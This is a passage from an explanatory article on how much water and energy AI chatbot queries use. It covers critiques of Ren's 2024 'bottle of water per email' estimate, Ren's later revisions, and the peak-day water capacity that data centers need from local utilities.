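A more even comparison would count only irrigation water for the almond (1.1 gallons) and both direct and indirect water for the query (1.4 milliliters). One almond then takes as much water as about 3,000 queries, which is less than a tenth of the number Altman claimed but still far more than most people send in a month.

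## What became of Ren's own estimates

Google's comparison used Ren's estimate that GPT-3 uses a half-liter bottle of water for every 10 to 50 requests. Ren also produced the better-known estimate that a chatbot uses a whole bottle to write one email, but that was for a different model.

### A bottle of water per email

In September 2024, the Washington Post reporters Verma and Tan worked with researchers at Ren's university on *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, which estimated that ChatGPT uses 140 Wh of electricity and 519 milliliters of water to write a 100-word email with GPT-4. If Google had compared Gemini's 0.26 milliliters with that water estimate, Gemini's figure would have looked 2,000 times smaller.

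Verma and Tan credit Ren with the calculation, which is for an average American data center, and refer readers to the GPT-3 paper for the full method. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) also attributes the 519 milliliters to that paper. But the paper gives an energy figure of 4 Wh for a page of text. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, hauntsaninja (2025), an OpenAI employee, calculated that the Post's energy figure is 175 times higher per word and could find no explanation for the difference.

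The water ratios, at least, seem to come from the paper. Multiplying 140 Wh by the sum of the US averages for direct and indirect water (0.55 and 3.142 liters per kWh) gives 517 milliliters, if the 140 Wh already includes the data center's overhead. Power plants consume about 440 milliliters of that, which many readers missed. The introduction to O'Neill's interview with Ren, *AI Is Everywhere Now—and It's Sucking Up a Lot of Water*, describes the whole bottle as cooling water. It also credits the figure to the Pew Research Center, which Verma and Tan had cited only for the number of Americans who use ChatGPT.

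The estimate of 140 Wh per email appears to have been far too high even in 2024. Masley points out that the servers running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so an email that used 140 Wh would have taken up an entire server for 50 seconds. These servers answer many prompts at once, in a few seconds each.

The other check compares the cost of the electricity with OpenAI's price. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh costs 0.84 cents, while hauntsaninja calculates that OpenAI charged 0.06 to 0.12 cents for an email of that length. The comparison is a little unfair to Ren because that price is for GPT-4o, a later and cheaper model. But even if the customer had paid six times as much, roughly OpenAI's original price for GPT-4, the electricity alone would have cost more.

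### Masley's reconstruction

Ren hadn't published a method for the 140 Wh, so in May 2026 Masley tried to work one out from Ren's public remarks. His reconstruction is a critic's inference. It goes like this:

1. On a podcast, Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 takes enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. That is about 273 Wh, or 137 Wh per email.
2. Ren said he had interpolated from small open models, using the common belief that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He also discussed emails of 100 to 200 words written by Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion.
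3. Ren's team later estimated that Llama-3-70B uses 17 Wh to write 500 words. At that rate a 150-word email takes 5.1 Wh.
4. GPT-4 supposedly has 26 times as many parameters, and 26 × 5.1 is 133 Wh, close to both the Tesla figure and the Post's.

Masley then lists four errors in this method and multiplies them together:

| Error, according to Masley | Factor by which it inflates the result |
|---|---|
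| Counting all of GPT-4's parameters | 6 |
| Scaling energy in proportion to the length of the answer | 1.5 |
| Starting from inefficient test hardware | 4 to 20 |
| Using an estimate for about 150 words as if it were for 100 | 1.5 |
| All four | 54 to 270 |

The first error, a serious one, is counting all of GPT-4's parameters as if they ran for every token. According to the same leak that gave the 1.8 trillion figure, GPT-4 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many blocks, only a few of which run for any one token. About 280 billion parameters would then be active at a time, four times as many as Llama-3-70B has, not 26 times. Computation depends on the active parameters, each of which requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* The inactive blocks still matter a little, since they take up memory on running chips.

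The hardware factor is the largest and the least certain. The Llama measurements came from a Microsoft research project, and Masley cites a later Microsoft paper, according to which estimates of this kind could be 4 to 20 times higher than real-world energy use. That range is a general warning about test conditions, and nobody has measured the factor for GPT-4.

Masley's second factor doesn't belong in the list. In his reconstruction, Ren's team scales energy up in proportion to length, from a 350-token answer to a 500-word page, and Ren then scales it back down in proportion to a 150-word email, so the scaling up cancels out. If energy rises more slowly than length, as Masley argues, a short email uses more than its proportional share, and scaling down in proportion to length made the estimate too low. Without the second factor, the email takes 0.8 to 3.9 Wh instead of Masley's 0.5 to 2.6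 Wh, and the 140 Wh estimate is still 36 to 180 times too high.

### Ren's answer

Ren has since described the method differently, so Masley probably has the steps wrong. Ren told a reporter for Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* that he took the energy estimate from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a free tool for estimating the footprint of AI requests. The water ratios came from technology companies' disclosures.

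He may still be right about the underlying problem, because EcoLogits also has to extrapolate from open models. According to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, its developers measure how energy per token rises with parameter count and apply that relationship to closed models, whose size they estimate from leaks. In *EcoLogits*, Rincé and Banse (2025) call their assumptions about closed models "educated guesses".

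Ren's account also fits the estimates the tool gave around that time. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*, a fact-check of a claim from February 2025, found that EcoLogits gave about 55 Wh for a tweet written by GPT-4. A full-length tweet is around 50 words, so a 100-word email would take about 110 Wh. Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist the fact-checkers consulted, thought the tool probably had the right order of magnitude, though with high uncertainty.

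Ren had another reason to believe a high estimate. In the interview with O'Neill, he described a paper in which researchers at a large technology company found energy use 10 times higher than expected, even with the latest optimizations. Companies have to answer users quickly, he explained, so they can't always wait to fill a server with requests. He compared a partly filled server to a 50-seat bus carrying five passengers.

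Ren told Sentient that the 2024 estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based" and shouldn't be used for ChatGPT in general or for today's systems. He told Knowable Magazine that it was outdated because models have become more efficient.

Ren maintains that his estimate was the best possible with the information available in 2024, whereas Masley thinks it was wrong from the start. Masley blurred this difference in a July interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), when he said that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". On the evidence, Masley is right about the number. The server and price checks support him, and so do Google's figures. They imply that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, and it is hard to see why writing a short email with GPT-4 would have taken 17 times as much.

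### Why 15 milliliters is still so high

After exchanging emails with Ren, Masley reported in late May 2026 that Ren's estimate had fallen to about 15 milliliters, including roughly 5 used at the data center. Masley described this as a figure for an average chatbot now, not a correction for GPT-4 in 2024. He added that Ren is still more concerned than Masley is about AI's overall water use.

Fifteen milliliters is a small amount of water, but it is about 15 times Google's figure with indirect water added. Both totals count direct and indirect water, so a difference in what was counted can't explain the gap. The power grid can't explain much of it either, since even with Washington State's hydropower, a Gemini prompt would use only 2.5 milliliters.

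The remaining factor is energy. At the US average ratios in Ren's GPT-3 paper, 15 milliliters corresponds to about 3.5 Wh of server energy per prompt, compared with Google's 0.22 Wh. Some of the difference could be real, because an average includes the long, energy-intensive prompts that Google's median leaves out, and other companies' models may be less efficient than Gemini. But if Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is even roughly right, ChatGPT is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

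Ren more likely started from the old estimate. Dividing 519 milliliters by 33, Google's reported improvement in energy per prompt, gives 15.7 milliliters, and Ren mentioned that 33-fold improvement to Sentient when discussing how estimates had changed. If he got the 15 this way, any error in the 140 Wh affects it too. The median Gemini prompt would have used about 33 milliliters in May 2024, a sixteenth of the Post's figure, and dividing both numbers by 33 leaves that ratio unchanged.

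EcoLogits' estimates have fallen further. Sentient reports that the tool now gives 6.11 milliliters of water for an email written by the free version of ChatGPT, 85 times lower than the Post's figure. Ren attributes the tool's change to new methods and newer data, so not all of that drop reflects more efficient AI.

The 5 milliliters of direct water also looks high. A data center would need a WUE of about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for a third of the total to be direct, at average US water intensity. Ren and his colleagues list 12 data center companies in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, and the highest WUE is 1.36. The five "hyperscale" companies on the list, which are major technology companies that run their own very large data centers, have a combined WUE of 0.55. At that WUE, the direct part of a 15-milliliter prompt would be about 2 milliliters.

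### From prompts to peak demand

Ren's recent research is about a different quantity, the water a data center needs on the hottest day of the year. A water utility has to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes that can meet the highest daily demand, even if they are partly idle for the rest of the year. Engineers compare peak and average demand using a peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. For homes and offices it is usually between 1.5 and 2.5.

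This factor can be much higher for data centers because many of them evaporate water only in hot weather. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, which Ren wrote with Yuelin Han, Pengfei Li and Caltech's Adam Wierman, gives an estimated factor of at least 6.45 for a data center in Iowa. A planned data center in Wisconsin would use an average of 23,000 gallons a day, but its requested capacity is 700,000 gallons a day, a factor of 30. It would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year.

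To estimate national demand, the team took average water use from the companies' 2024 sustainability reports and projected it to 2030 with growth rates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They then multiplied by a peaking factor of 4.5 and subtracted the capacity that data centers already needed in 2024:

| Millions of gallons per day | Low growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily use, 2030 | 223 | 402 |
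| Peak capacity needed, 2030 | 1,003 | 1,809 |
| Peak capacity needed, 2024 | 306 | 357 |
| Added capacity, 2024 to 2030 | 697 | 1,451 |
| Added capacity if WUE falls 10% a year | 227 | 604 |

New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. Building the added capacity in the first scenario would cost $7 billion to $58 billion, at the $10 million to $40 million per million gallons the team found in 17 water projects. Over a year, though, data centers would take only 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water US public systems withdraw.

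The capacity figures are proportional to the factor of 4.5, which the team calls conservative. Several planned data centers have factors of 6 to 8. But a study of Northern Virginia put the combined factor for its many data centers at 3.5 to 3.7, and a factor of 3 would lower the range to about 465 to 967 million gallons. Operators also request more capacity than they expect to use, and some utilities already have spare capacity. The lower scenario may be too optimistic, though, because companies often reduce annual water use by limiting evaporative cooling to the hottest days, which can leave the peak almost as high as before.

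A town can't use a per-prompt figure to judge whether it has enough water, partly because the figure relies on an annual average. Ren's team estimates that one data center campus in Leesburg, Virginia, has a planned WUE of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour on its peak day, while the operator's annual average across Northern Virginia was 0.14. At those rates, a prompt that takes 0.22 Wh of server energy would directly use 0.03 milliliters of water on average and 0.25 on the hottest day. Both amounts are tiny, but the utility has to plan for the peak, which is about eight times the average.

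Per-prompt figures don't show how much water a town must supply, even when multiplied by the number of prompts. A billion ChatGPT queries at Altman's 0.32 milliliters each would use about 85,000 gallons, but one large data center can take more than a million gallons on a hot day. Data centers are also used to train models, make videos and run ordinary cloud services, all of which add to the demand. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

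Ren made this case to Vermont's legislature in February 2026. He wrote in his slides, *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), that data centers have no "national reservoir" to draw on and that local water capacity can limit what a community can host. He took no position for or against any project. Fengqi You, an energy systems researcher at Cornell, similarly told WIRED that AI's water use isn't a nationwide crisis in the near term but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water.

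Ren thinks some data centers should keep using water, since dry cooling takes more electricity just when the grid is busiest. He and his coauthors recommend that companies report their peak water use and become "Pipe Neutral", which means adding or freeing up as much local water capacity as they take. That won't always be possible, because "money can't buy more snowpack," as Ren told Danelski (2026).
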